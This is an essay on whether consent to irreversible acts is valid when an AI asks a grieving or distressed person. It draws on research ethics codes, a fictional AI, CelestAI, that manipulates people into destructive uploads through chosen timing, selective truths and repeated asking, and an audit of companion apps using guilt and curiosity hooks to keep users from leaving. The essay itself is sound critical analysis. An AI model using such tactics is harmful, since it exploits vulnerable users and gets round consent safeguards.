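# Consent to Something Irreversible When an AI Asks a Person in Distress

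## What valid consent requires, and how distress and permanence strain it

Consent is agreement that changes what other people may do to someone. Except in an emergency, a surgeon who opens a patient's chest commits assault unless she has agreed to it. Consent is valid when the person was, at the time of agreeing, capable, informed and free enough for their agreement to make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Most of the careful thinking about these conditions comes from medicine and medical research, where doctors and scientists have long had to ask people to accept risks. Conversational AI systems can now ask for consent too, at any hour, and some of the people they ask are grieving or frightened. Consent to a permanent act is irreversible, meaning that a later change of mind comes too late.

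Imagine a woman whose husband died in hospital at four this morning. At nine, a chatbot writes to her on behalf of the company that stores his messages and voice recordings. It offers to build a talking likeness of him. In return, the company wants permission to erase the original recordings once the likeness exists, to pass copies of the couple's messages to partner firms, and to keep the likeness running permanently, with no right for her to end it. The only button is marked "I agree". She is a healthy forty-six-year-old accountant who has been awake for thirty hours.

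Whether her yes would be valid is a separate question from whether the company does wrong by asking now. A request can be wrong even if she turns it down, and a valid yes does not always mean the asker did nothing wrong.

### The conditions and the codes

Codes of research ethics do not bind the company, because it is not running a study. They are still the best place to start, because they set out what valid consent requires when the person asking wants something and the person asked may gain nothing. *Decision-Making Capacity*, Hawkins and Charland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the checklist that many health professionals use: the person has the capacity to decide, has received the relevant information, understands it, and chooses voluntarily.

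The codes arrange the same material slightly differently. In the United States the founding text is the Belmont Report of 1979, written by a national commission and available online from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as *Read the Belmont Report*. It names three elements of consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Common Rule, the US regulation on federally backed research, gives such conditions legal force in its consent section, 45 CFR 46.116 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), cover research worldwide. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a statement of principles that dates from 1964 and was last revised in October 2024, likewise requires free and informed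 consent from anyone able to give it.

Disclosure is the easiest condition to state and probably the easiest to fake. The Belmont Report lists the usual items, such as the procedure, its purpose, its risks and the alternatives, but concedes that a list does not settle how much to tell. It rejects doctors' customary practice as a standard, and says that even what a reasonable patient would want to know seems too little, since a research subject takes on risks that his own care does not require. It suggests the standard of a "reasonable volunteer" instead. The widow is closer to the volunteer than to the patient, because she does not need a likeness today. The Common Rule uses a reasonable person standard, but also requires the consent to open with a short statement of the key facts that bear on the decision. By that standard, the chatbot should disclose the loss of the recordings in its first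 sentence rather than on the ninth screen.

A person can receive all the relevant information and still not understand it. The Belmont Report says that rushed or disorganised explanations, or too little time to think, can impair a person's choice. It also says that the duty to check comprehension grows with the seriousness of the risk, which matters a good deal for anything irreversible. Pressing a button to agree does not show that a person understood what she read.

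On timing, the Common Rule lets an investigator seek consent only under circumstances that give the person "sufficient opportunity to discuss and consider" and that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. The rule governs the asking, so an investigator who asks in the wrong circumstances has broken it before anyone answers. A review board may approve a procedure that leaves out some items of disclosure, but it may not drop the opportunity to consider unless it waives consent altogether, and the general waiver covers only research of minimal risk. In its *Informed Consent Information Sheet*, the FDA, the US drug regulator, interprets similar words in its own parallel rule as including enough time to think and ask questions. The CIOMS guidelines go further and give each person as much time as she needs, including time to consult family. None of these texts sets a number of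 hours or days, but it is difficult to see how nine o'clock that morning could satisfy any of them.

### Capacity, judged one decision at a time

Distress seems to threaten capacity most directly. Nearly all writers on the subject divide capacity into four abilities: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating what they mean for one's own life, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a stroke patient may have the first three but be unable to express a choice.

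The widow can express a choice by pressing a button. She can probably also understand what she is told, and could say, if asked, that the company erases the recordings. It is less certain that she appreciates this information, which means at least believing that it applies to her. Five hours after a death, a person may know that her husband is dead and still half expect him to phone. She could repeat the fact about the recordings without grasping that she is the one who will miss them. To reason about the choice, she would have to compare the options (a likeness now, a likeness next spring, or no likeness and the recordings kept) in light of what she cares about.

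Capacity is judged separately for each decision, partly because decisions differ in what they demand. On the CIOMS account, the same person may be unable to decide about treatment for a disease but able to decide whether she wants a meal, and someone who lacks capacity today may have it later. The widow might be able to choose the funeral music this morning but not to weigh the erasure of the recordings, and by next Tuesday she might be able to do that too. The other reason is that a blanket judgment can take away too much. Outside medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a global finding of incompetence can remove a person's control of money and living arrangements all at once, far more than the facts about any one decision would justify.

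Treating an incapable person as capable leaves her unprotected, but it is also a serious error to treat a capable person as incapable, because that denies her control over her own life. Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers must presume capacity until someone shows otherwise, and a psychiatric diagnosis is not enough by itself to show incapacity. Ordinary grief, which is not a diagnosis, can hardly be stronger evidence of incapacity. Whether acute distress removes the four abilities is an empirical question, and there is some evidence on it from emergency medicine.

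Even if the widow has all four abilities, her decision may not be autonomous, because a person can have them all and still be responding to pressure. Clinicians and lawyers developed the notion of capacity mostly from practice, not from a philosophical theory of autonomy. Philosophers' theories were too abstract to test at a bedside and so demanding that they would disqualify many ordinary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry therefore leaves open whether a competent decision is also an autonomous one.

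### Coercion, undue influence, manipulation, exploitation

The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to another to get compliance. It would be coercion if the chatbot told the widow that the company would wipe her husband's account at noon unless she agreed. Undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward or some other overture, such as an offer to pay for the funeral if she agrees before the undertaker calls. If such an offer is so attractive that it distorts her judgment of the risks and leads her to accept serious harm, it is more narrowly called undue inducement. The report adds that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable, so even a routine discount may be undue while she is newly bereaved.

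The Belmont Report states that it is impossible to say exactly where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. It classes a threat to withdraw health services that a person has a right to as undue influence, although such a threat looks like coercion by the report's own definition.

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, follows the philosophers of technology Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum in treating manipulation as hidden influence, which often works through some weakness in how a person decides. It needs neither a threat nor an offer. The intent must be hidden, but the content may be in plain view. A photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet plays on fear but isn't manipulative in this sense, because everyone can see what it is for. If the company's software has found that the widow replies within a minute whenever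 a message contains her husband's pet name for her, and puts that name into the request, she can see the name but not why it is there. Unlike a coerced person, who knows what is happening to her but lacks a decent alternative, the widow has alternatives but cannot examine what is influencing her.

That example also shows why a request from an AI may be worse than one from a human. A salesman would have to know the couple to find the name. Cohen argues that machine learning can find such individual weak points in behavioural data, adjust the appeal as people respond, and do this for very many people without tiring.

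DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, define manipulation more broadly, as any action that exploits vulnerability for the actor's own or an institution's interest, whether or not anything is hidden. By that definition, even the plain nine o'clock message could be manipulative. The narrower definition seems more useful, if only because the broader one includes exploitation, which is a different wrong.

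Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness or need. Suppose the company openly charges the widow $9,000 for a copy of one voicemail that costs it nothing to send, and she pays and considers herself better off. Nobody threatened or tricked her. Many people would still say the company abused her position, though theories of exploitation disagree about what makes the advantage unfair. Her agreement to pay may well be valid even if the company wronged her by asking that price.

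### Vulnerable for a week

All these wrongs happen more easily when the person is vulnerable, and research ethics has two ways of deciding who is. The older way is to list vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions as groups that researchers might keep recruiting because they were available and easy to manipulate. A list is useful because a committee can apply it to a study plan without meeting any participants, and an investigator cannot easily argue around it.

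The lists leave out the widow because they are based on group membership, while her vulnerability comes from an event. DiPaola and Calo similarly criticize the law for tending to treat vulnerability as a status that a person either has or lacks. Their example is an adult man without any disability who goes through a trauma, starts drinking to cope and becomes attached to a companion chatbot. He gets no special protection because he belongs to no protected group.

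The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that vulnerability be understood as layers rather than as a label. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, quotes her view that layers "may be acquired, as well as removed, one by one". Layers can overlap, and they depend on a person's relation to her surroundings. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, an analysis of ethical problems during the Covid-19 pandemic, adds the idea of triggers, the conditions that turn a standing disposition to suffer harm into actual vulnerability.

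The widow has several layers of vulnerability, most of them triggered by her husband's death. She has not slept, she is alone in the house until her sister's train arrives, and the bank has frozen the joint account. The company asking for her permission also holds the only recordings of her husband's voice. By the following week she has slept, her sister is there, and the bank has released the money, but the company's hold over the recordings remains and will not go away with time. Only the layered view captures this situational vulnerability. It also allows us to stop classing her as vulnerable when her situation changes, which a list of vulnerable groups would not. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* observes that the label "vulnerable" is hard to remove once a group has it, and that the default response is frequently to exclude the group from research.

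Research ethics codes recognize, to some extent, that vulnerability can depend on a person's circumstances as well as their group. The Belmont Report's sentence on inducements refers to an especially vulnerable subject without naming a group, and the report says that judgments about a person's autonomy should be reviewed from time to time. The 2016 CIOMS guidelines try to avoid labelling entire classes of people as vulnerable, and they count temporary circumstances among the sources of vulnerability.

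In practice, though, somebody has to notice the layers. Under the CIOMS guidelines, an ethics committee can order protections only for a study's participants collectively, and the researcher on the spot has to judge the individual case. In the widow's kitchen, the company's software makes that judgment. The hour, the typing errors and the news of the death would tell a careful asker to wait, but a manipulative asker would use them. A cruder rule that forbids such requests for some days after any death would miss a few people and delay others needlessly, but it would not depend on the company's good faith.

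### Three kinds of permanence

The single button grants three permissions, each permanent for a different reason. Nobody can restore the recordings once they are erased. Once the couple's messages go to partner firms, the widow still has her own copies, but she cannot track down every duplicate or make strangers forget what they read. The clause that keeps the likeness running is permanent only because the contract does not let her withdraw, since the company could switch the likeness off tomorrow.

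Research ethics is strictest about promises that would bind the participant. Under the Common Rule, she may stop at any time without penalty, and no consent form may make her waive her legal rights. The same regulation places far looser limits on the use of her information. The form may warn her that researchers might remove her name from her data and then reuse or share them without asking again, and under what the rule calls broad consent, storage can be indefinite. Her data can therefore remain in use after she leaves the study. The codes do not forbid acts with lasting physical effects, but the Belmont Report says review committees should be "extraordinarily insistent" on the justification when research carries a significant risk of serious impairment.

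Defenders of binding promises can fairly reply that people sometimes have good reason to bind themselves in advance. The CIOMS guidelines accept advance directives, in which a person states while capable what should happen if she later loses capacity. But she writes the directive when she is better able to decide than she will be when it applies. The widow would make her promise on her most exhausted morning, and it would bind her through all the calmer years afterward. Even advance directives are open to dispute. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and that what they value now should weigh more than what they once wrote down.

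Which safeguard can help depends on the kind of permanence. A waiting period delays the act after the person agrees. A cancellation right lets the act go ahead and gives the person some days to reverse the agreement, and a company might well offer it as a generous version of a waiting period. Suppose the widow presses the button on Monday and regrets it on Thursday. With a seven-day waiting period, the recordings still exist on Thursday and she can keep them by saying no. With a fourteen-day cancellation right and immediate erasure, she can cancel the contract and get back any fee, but she can't recover the recordings erased on Monday, even if the cancellation period is extended to a year.

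Cancellation works completely for the promise, since she only wants to end the arrangement. It works only partly for the messages, because it can stop further sharing but cannot bring back what has already gone out, whereas a delay before the first transfer protects all of them. A company could also keep the recordings in a locked archive for a month after it "erases" them. Cancellation would then be useful, but only because the archive serves as a waiting period before the real erasure.

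Delay can also do harm. A patient whose treatment must start within the hour cannot wait. Whether a fixed wait does more good than harm is an empirical question, and the American rule requiring thirty days before sterilisation provides some evidence. It also matters what happens when the waiting period ends. If the company goes ahead unless the widow objects, she could lose the recordings because she cannot bear to open the message. Requiring a second yes would keep them safe if she doesn't answer. Asking her once for that second yes is confirmation, but asking again after she hasn't answered is repeated asking, which a chatbot can continue for as long as the company allows.

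## A fictional AI that may act only with permission

*Friendship is Optimal*, a story that a writer using the name Iceman published online in 2012, has as its main character an AI that asks for people's consent with unlimited patience. The story is fan fiction about the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*, and Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to the dangers of careless AI design. A games company builds the AI, CelestAI, to run an online game set in Equestria, the cartoon's world of talking ponies. Hanna, the head of the company, gives it a single goal, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". She also sets some restrictions, including that it may move a person's mind into the game only if that person agrees.

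The story works as a thought experiment, though it is not evidence about real AI systems. It keeps the consent rule fixed and gives the asker far more skill and patience than any salesman has, so the rule alone cannot prevent whatever still goes wrong.

### What counts as a yes

In the story, uploading copies a person's mind into the game's computers and destroys the body in the process, so nobody can return. According to TV Tropes, a fan wiki about fiction, a person must agree aloud or in writing before CelestAI can upload them. They don't have to understand the agreement or be in a sound frame of mind, and merely repeating the right words counts as consent.

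Hanna's colleague Lars, who cares mostly about money and status, visits one of the centres where people can talk to CelestAI and enter the game. He gets drunk on a single virtual beer. TV Tropes suggests that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol straight into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. CelestAI tells David, a lonely young man with no luck in dating, that most attractive women chase a minority of "bad boys" and that people have lied to him about this all his life. The story leaves open whether that is true, but it works on David. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away from home to a centre and becomes a winged pony. Many of the first people to enter the game are terminally ill.

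As more people leave, the world outside the game gets worse. Some of them did essential but unpleasant jobs, and before his own upload Lars finds that his money buys less and less. CelestAI never uploads anyone who hasn't said yes, and it lets the last man on Earth, who never agrees, die as a human. Then it takes the planet apart for computing material and kills everything else that lives there.

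Several of those yeses fail the ordinary conditions of valid consent. Lars lacked capacity while he was drunk, and Rachel is a child. Hanna could have excluded both with a slightly longer rule, such as one accepting only a sober adult who could explain in their own words what was about to happen. David would pass that test because he is sober, knows that uploading is final, and wants to go. If there is a problem with his consent, it is in how CelestAI obtained it.

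Lars later gives a second permission that is even harder to fault. CelestAI also needs consent to alter an uploaded mind, and Lars, now a pony named Hoppy Times, spends a miserable first month in his new body. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused the change at the start. He demands to know why CelestAI did not arrange for him to come to want it. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did, by letting him have the bad month. He sincerely asks for the alteration, and nobody has lied to him or threatened him.

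### True statements, chosen and timed

Hanna's restrictions partly cover lying and coercion. CelestAI may tell employees of the games company only what it believes to be true. It rarely lies outright to anyone else, because it could lose their trust, and relies on omissions and exact wording instead. It may not coerce anyone into uploading. When Lars objects that it does so anyway, it answers that putting people in situations where, "by their own choices", they become more likely to upload isn't coercion.

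Two readers of the story argued in an online forum over whether this is legitimate persuasion. One distinguished persuasion from tampering. On this view, you may try to talk a person into anything, even a murder, by telling them facts they don't know, showing them that two of their preferences conflict, or giving them a moral argument they haven't met before. But you may not hum a tune that happens to overwrite a preference in their brain, because that change wouldn't follow from who the person was before, as a change made by argument does. This reader thought CelestAI mostly changes people's plans by giving them selected information, which the view permits. The reader also admitted that the distinction isn't found in nature and exists only because people care about it.

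The other reader denied that the line would hold. CelestAI changes what people want by choosing how to present facts, which ones to leave out, what stories to build around them and what circumstances to arrange. No human being has fully consistent preferences, and a strong enough persuader can use every inconsistency to move someone, one reasonable step at a time, to almost any position. If you forbid the tune, the AI will get the same result by conversation, so this reader saw no rational reason to prefer one method to the other.

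The argument about small steps seems right. A rule that listed the permitted kinds of statement would let through nearly everything CelestAI tells David. But how he is brought to agree can still matter, because consent depends entirely on how an outcome comes about. A woman ends up without her car whether she gives it to her brother or he takes it while she sleeps, but she consents only if she gives it to him.

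Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as hidden influence suggests a more practical test, which is whether the asker could explain why it chose this fact and this moment and still expect the request to succeed. A surgeon who brings up an operation today because the scan came back this morning loses nothing by giving that reason. If CelestAI had told David that it was bringing up his love life that evening because it expected him to be at his loneliest, the remark about bad boys would probably have lost much of its force. The test is limited because a person in desperate need may say yes even after hearing exactly how the asker picked the moment. Any complaint must then be about the use of that need rather than secrecy.

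Arranging people's circumstances raises a different problem. Philosophers use the word coercion both for a wrong that one agent does to another and for the bad condition of being unfree or under someone else's power. CelestAI may avoid the wrong, at least as Hanna defined it, and still leave the last people on an emptying planet in that condition. Whether the asker made refusal worse seems to matter most. A lifeguard who throws a rope to a drowning swimmer did not create the danger, but CelestAI helped empty the towns. It can truthfully reply that each person who left chose to leave, but it asked each of them knowing what their leaving would do to the people who stayed.

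More rules like these may not help. Another reader answered the story with a dialogue in which a man orders an AI to stop trying to persuade him to give up his body. The AI obeys, then asks permission to make a prediction, and predicts that copies of him in a simulation will be safe if and only if he agrees.

### Asking until the answer is yes

On a page of readers' worries about the story, TV Tropes adds that CelestAI will keep trying "no matter how many times you reject", and that a yes said in anger or frustration will count. Fans inferred this, but it follows from the rule as Hanna wrote it. CelestAI can ask again after every refusal, but a person who says yes has no chance to change their answer. A spin-off by another author is titled *Always Say No*, which is the only policy that works against CelestAI. According to TV Tropes' summary, its hero is Greg, a former soldier who helps CelestAI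 reach willing people stranded in a collapsing world while he tries to resist its attempts to get him to join them.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the asymmetry favours the asker. Suppose that a woman has a 2% chance of saying yes to any one request. The chance that she refuses a hundred times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that she says yes at least once is about 87%. In general, the chance of at least one yes in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a yes to each request. With *p* at 2%, this chance passes one half at the thirty-fifth request. To keep her total chance of saying yes over a hundred requests at 2%, she would have to lower her chance per request to about one in five thousand.

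The calculation assumes that each of her answers is independent of the others, but most people who refuse have a reason, and the reason is still there the next day. If two people in a hundred will agree the first time and the other ninety-eight never will, their average chance per request is also 2%, but after a hundred rounds of asking only two people will have agreed. If instead half of them have a 4% chance each time and the rest have none, about 49% of the group would agree within a hundred requests. So long as each person's chance stays fixed, differences between people can only pull the figure below 87%.

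But the chance may change with repeated asking. Some people become more resistant when pestered. Others get tired, and an asker that learns from each refusal which arguments came closest to working should do better the next time. Studies of hospital staff who approach bereaved families about organ donation provide some real data on second requests, which an invented number can't replace.

In the simple model, if her chance of agreeing is 2% at every request, she is as reluctant at the seventieth as she was at the first, and a yes then comes by chance. Her sixty-nine refusals are better evidence of what she wants than her one agreement, yet only the agreement has any effect.

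Requiring CelestAI to wait a week after every yes and then get another before acting would correct much of this. If the person's answers were still independent, with a 2% chance of a yes each time, each request would lead to an upload 0.04% of the time, and a hundred requests would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 87%. Someone who truly wanted to go, and had a 95% chance of saying yes whenever CelestAI asked, would say yes both times about 90% of the time, with a week's delay, and could raise the matter herself if she didn't. The simpler remedy is to give a no a lasting effect, for example by letting only the person who said it reopen the question.

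### Picking the day

Limiting the number of requests does little to protect a person if the AI can choose when to ask. In a second example, also with invented numbers, a man has a 1% chance of agreeing on twenty-nine days of a thirty-day month and a 40% chance on the remaining day, perhaps the day his girlfriend leaves him. An AI that asks once on a random day succeeds 2.3% of the time, the average over the thirty days. An AI that can recognise the bad day and makes a single, polite request then succeeds 40% of the time, about seventeen times as often.

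Asking him every day for thirty days would succeed about 55% of the time, so one well-timed request achieves most of what thirty would. An asker that picks the bad day only half the time, and an ordinary day otherwise, still succeeds about 20% of the time. It does not need CelestAI's powers to find the bad day, because people often say when they are having one. Some tell companion apps, which already make appeals to keep lonely users talking.

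Requiring a second yes also works well here, as long as the man gives his second answer on an ordinary day. His chance of agreeing on the bad day and again a week later is 40% of 1%, or 0.4%.

A person may be far more willing on one day because she learns something that day, so an exceptional day is not always one to distrust. A woman who has turned CelestAI down for years and then hears that she has a month to live has a new reason to accept, and she will still have it the next morning. The man whose girlfriend has left has mostly a feeling, which may lift by the weekend. We can't distinguish these two cases from the probabilities alone, but a waiting period lets us learn what each person would say a week later.

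### Void, valid or voidable

Suppose, then, that CelestAI picked David's loneliest evening, told him only true things, and got his yes. There are three plausible verdicts on it.

David's agreement might be void, meaning it never had any effect. CelestAI would then have destroyed his body without permission, as if he had said nothing. Lars's drunken agreement and Rachel's are void, but treating David's the same way would rule out too many other decisions. Lonely people take jobs abroad, enter monasteries and marry, often because they are lonely, and someone usually stands to gain when they do. If an agreement were void whenever a lonely person said yes to someone who stood to gain, lonely people would lose control over the decisions that might make them less lonely. Treating an agreement as void also ignores what the exploited person thinks of it, even if he is delighted with it.

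The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer allowed for a different verdict, that the consent is valid but the request is still wrong. In *Exploitation* (1996) he argued that one side can exploit the other even when both validly consent and both gain, if the stronger side takes an unfairly large share. His benchmark is roughly the price the two would have reached in a competitive market, where neither could profit from the other's special plight. An English court dealt with such a case in 1903, after the master of a tug offered a ship in danger the choice of £1,000 or no rope. The ship's master agreed, and he was certainly better off than if the tug had steamed away, but the judge cut the price to £200.

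Wertheimer took seriously a puzzle in this view. If making no offer would have been permissible, how can it be worse to make one that leaves the other person better off? He did not think that such an offer, even when it is wrong, should automatically be banned, because a ban may deprive the weaker party of a deal she has good reason to want.

His benchmark fits the $9,000 voicemail in the widow's example much better than David's case. David pays nothing. If life in Equestria is as good as CelestAI says, he gets an enormous benefit and CelestAI gets only one more satisfied user, so by that benchmark nobody exploited him. Robert Goodin instead placed the wrong of exploitation in pressing an advantage against someone whom one ought to protect, and Ruth Sample placed it in failing to respect the other person's worth. Nicholas Vrousalis treats exploitation as a form of domination, in which one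 party uses its power over another to benefit itself. Under all three theories, what CelestAI does to David can be wrong however good the bargain is. They seem closer to the truth about a request made to a person in distress, because people usually object to the use of the distress and only sometimes to the terms.

Perhaps the most accurate description of David's case is that he gave valid consent to a request CelestAI was wrong to make. That is of little use to him, because his agreement stands even though CelestAI deserves blame.

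Courts can do more for an exploited person by treating an agreement as voidable, which means that it takes effect but the wronged party may later have it set aside. The best-known example involving feelings is *Louth v Diprose*, a 1992 decision of the High Court of Australia. Louis Diprose, a solicitor, was infatuated with Carol Louth, who did not return his feelings. She told him that she was about to lose the house she was living in and would kill herself if that happened. He bought it for her for nearly $60,000 and, at her insistence, put it in her name. Some years later they fell out. He asked for the house, and she refused to give it up.

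The trial judge found that Louth had manufactured an atmosphere of crisis where no real crisis existed, and the High Court upheld the judge's decision that the house should go to Diprose. Under the Australian doctrine of unconscionable conduct, a court can set a transaction aside if one party was at a special disadvantage that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests, and the other party knew this and took advantage of it. Once the disadvantaged party shows this, the other party must prove that the transaction was fair.

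Diprose clearly had capacity. He was a lawyer giving away a house, and he knew what a transfer of title was. The majority nevertheless found that his infatuation put him at a special disadvantage, which Louth knowingly used. Justice Toohey dissented because he thought Diprose understood the situation and chose to be generous. The legal scholar Lisa Sarmas later criticised the judges for relying on stereotypes of a besotted man and a scheming woman, and for giving too little weight to Louth's own poverty. Both objections show how hard it is for a court to decide, years later, which of two people was vulnerable. But the doctrine fits David's position closely. His loneliness corresponds to Diprose's infatuation, and the circumstances CelestAI arranged correspond to Louth's false crisis.

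Voidability also rightly leaves the choice with the exploited person. If Diprose had stayed happy with his gift, nobody else could have undone it. Voidability doesn't go too far, as a verdict of void would, and it gives the exploited person more than a moral judgment in his favour.

All of this depends on the house still existing in 1992, so that Louth could sign it over. After an upload, there is no body to give back. A court also needs a claimant who can say that the bargain was a bad one, but the mind that was David now lives in a world that CelestAI designed to please it, and CelestAI can alter that mind further with the mind's permission. If this David says he is glad he agreed, his statement is weak evidence that the man in the chair that evening was fairly asked.

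Readers of the story disagree about whether the uploaded David is the same man. Some hold that a destructive upload is like falling asleep and waking up elsewhere. Others hold that it is death, and that the upload creates someone new with the dead person's memories. The uploaded David would remember falling asleep and waking up either way, so asking him cannot settle the question. Full disclosure before the upload would have to include this uncertainty.

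Permanence also weakens the incentive to behave well. Someone in Louth's position knows that a court may take the house away, so they have a reason to behave better at the start. An asker whose act nobody can undo has no such reason, and gains most by acting as soon as the person says yes, before they can reconsider. A court could still punish the company behind the request, and that prospect might deter some companies, but punishment would not restore the widow's recordings.

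When an act is irreversible, the question the High Court asked years afterwards has to be asked beforehand. Until CelestAI starts the upload, David's agreement can be undone, as Diprose's gift was, and he can do it himself without a judge. A waiting period gives him more time to do so. An asker that knows a person is in distress and stands to gain from a yes should also bear the burden of proving that its request was fair before it acts on the answer.

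### The case for asking a dying person now

A serious defence of CelestAI is that caution also leads to deaths. If uploading really preserves a person, then everyone who dies while waiting for it loses everything the wait was meant to protect. About 170,000 people die in the world each day, so more than a million would die during a compulsory week's delay for everybody. On this view, David's loneliness is a small matter, and an asker that gave up after one polite refusal would be abandoning someone it could save. Many people would ask a friend more than once to see a doctor about a lump, and would choose the moment with care.

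Desperation doesn't invalidate a dying person's consent either. Patients agree to emergency surgery because the alternative is death, and nobody thinks that surgeons coerce them. In both cases, the one asking for consent did not cause the illness. The terminally ill people who upload early in the story may have the most to gain from CelestAI's offer, and they could miss it altogether by waiting a week.

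Gwern Branwen reports in *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fandom, that readers split about evenly over whether the story showed a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction, he writes, was that Equestria would be hell but still "better than our world today". According to TV Tropes, some fans had to be told that Iceman meant the story as horror.

The defence depends on uploading being survival, which readers dispute. If uploading is death, CelestAI's haste causes deaths instead of preventing them. Even if the person survives, the argument justifies speed only where waiting is dangerous, and for most people it isn't. A healthy man in his twenties has well under a one in ten thousand chance of dying in any given week, so waiting a week adds almost no risk for David, while a patient with five days left would die before the week was over. The million deaths are therefore a reason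 to exempt the dying from the delay, but not to hurry David.

The defence also does not justify most of CelestAI's methods. A dying woman can see the point of the offer without a drink or a secretly chosen moment. Her illness is reason enough, and CelestAI could tell her exactly why it was asking that day without weakening its case. Asking her again is easier to justify if her condition has changed since she refused, or if she seems to have misunderstood what she was refusing. If she understood and said no, another request gives her nothing she can use and takes up some of the time she has left.

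An exemption for urgent cases invites abuse, because an AI that wants everyone's consent has a motive to treat every case as urgent or, like CelestAI, to create the urgency itself. Somebody else would have to confirm that the danger is real and that the AI did not cause it. For a terminal illness, the patient's own doctor could do this in an afternoon, which would leave a woman with five days to live more than four days to decide.

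## Companion apps and consent assistants

Companion apps are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. Most of their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when a user stays longer or pays more. A hospital could use much the same software to explain an operation to a patient and record her decision, but nobody there should profit from her saying yes. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of the technology from the effects of who benefits from the answer.

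### Asking again at goodbye

A user who says goodbye to a companion app is turning down more conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps respond. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. More than half of the longest conversations did, so the most absorbed users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

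The researchers then audited six popular apps, running 200 conversations with each. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Its 200 replies contained none. The paper's abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but no human users took part.

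To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own chatbot, Jessie. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with Jessie for fifteen minutes and then sent a prewritten goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, among other things, how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results from De Freitas and colleagues. The first column of figures totals more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

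| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds stayed (average) | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
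| Fear of missing out: there is something to gain by staying | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: the user may not go without permission | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | – | – | – |

All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective was an appeal to curiosity, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and the paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after it. It kept people for about eighty more seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond with the companion.

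Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, while anger explained many of the short, correcting messages that followed the cruder tactics. Neither guilt nor people's ratings of enjoyment explained the extra time they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. When Jessie wrote that it was grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

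The goodbyes in these experiments were staged: participants had finished the fifteen minutes they were paid for, had no history with Jessie, and sent a farewell because the researchers told them to. A widower who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave, or he might have learned to ignore its attempts to keep him talking. We can't tell which from these experiments.

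Companies run some risk by using these tactics, but mostly with the crude ones. The arm-grabbing reply made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others about the app and to say its maker deserved a lawsuit. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that looked only at its own figures would therefore drop the arm-grabbing reply and keep the curiosity hook.

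Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, when they showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed a sexual role-play or a commercial agenda, but they often took flattery and politeness for ordinary helpfulness. Some recognised that a reply was manipulative and still preferred it because it was comforting or convenient.

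The narrower definition of manipulation requires a hidden intention, so whether the apps' replies meet it depends on how they arose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the apps' instructions or the tactics emerged from training. If nobody chose them, there may have been no intention to hide. The company loses that defence once it learns what its app is doing, because keeping a profitable tactic is also a choice. Flourish shows that an app can avoid these tactics. It had no paid extras to sell at the time, which fits the idea that the business model drives the behaviour, but one app is too few to prove it.

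The previous chapter's remedy for repeated asking was to give a refusal some lasting effect. A companion app could easily do this by just saying goodbye when the user does.

### Selling at an emotional moment

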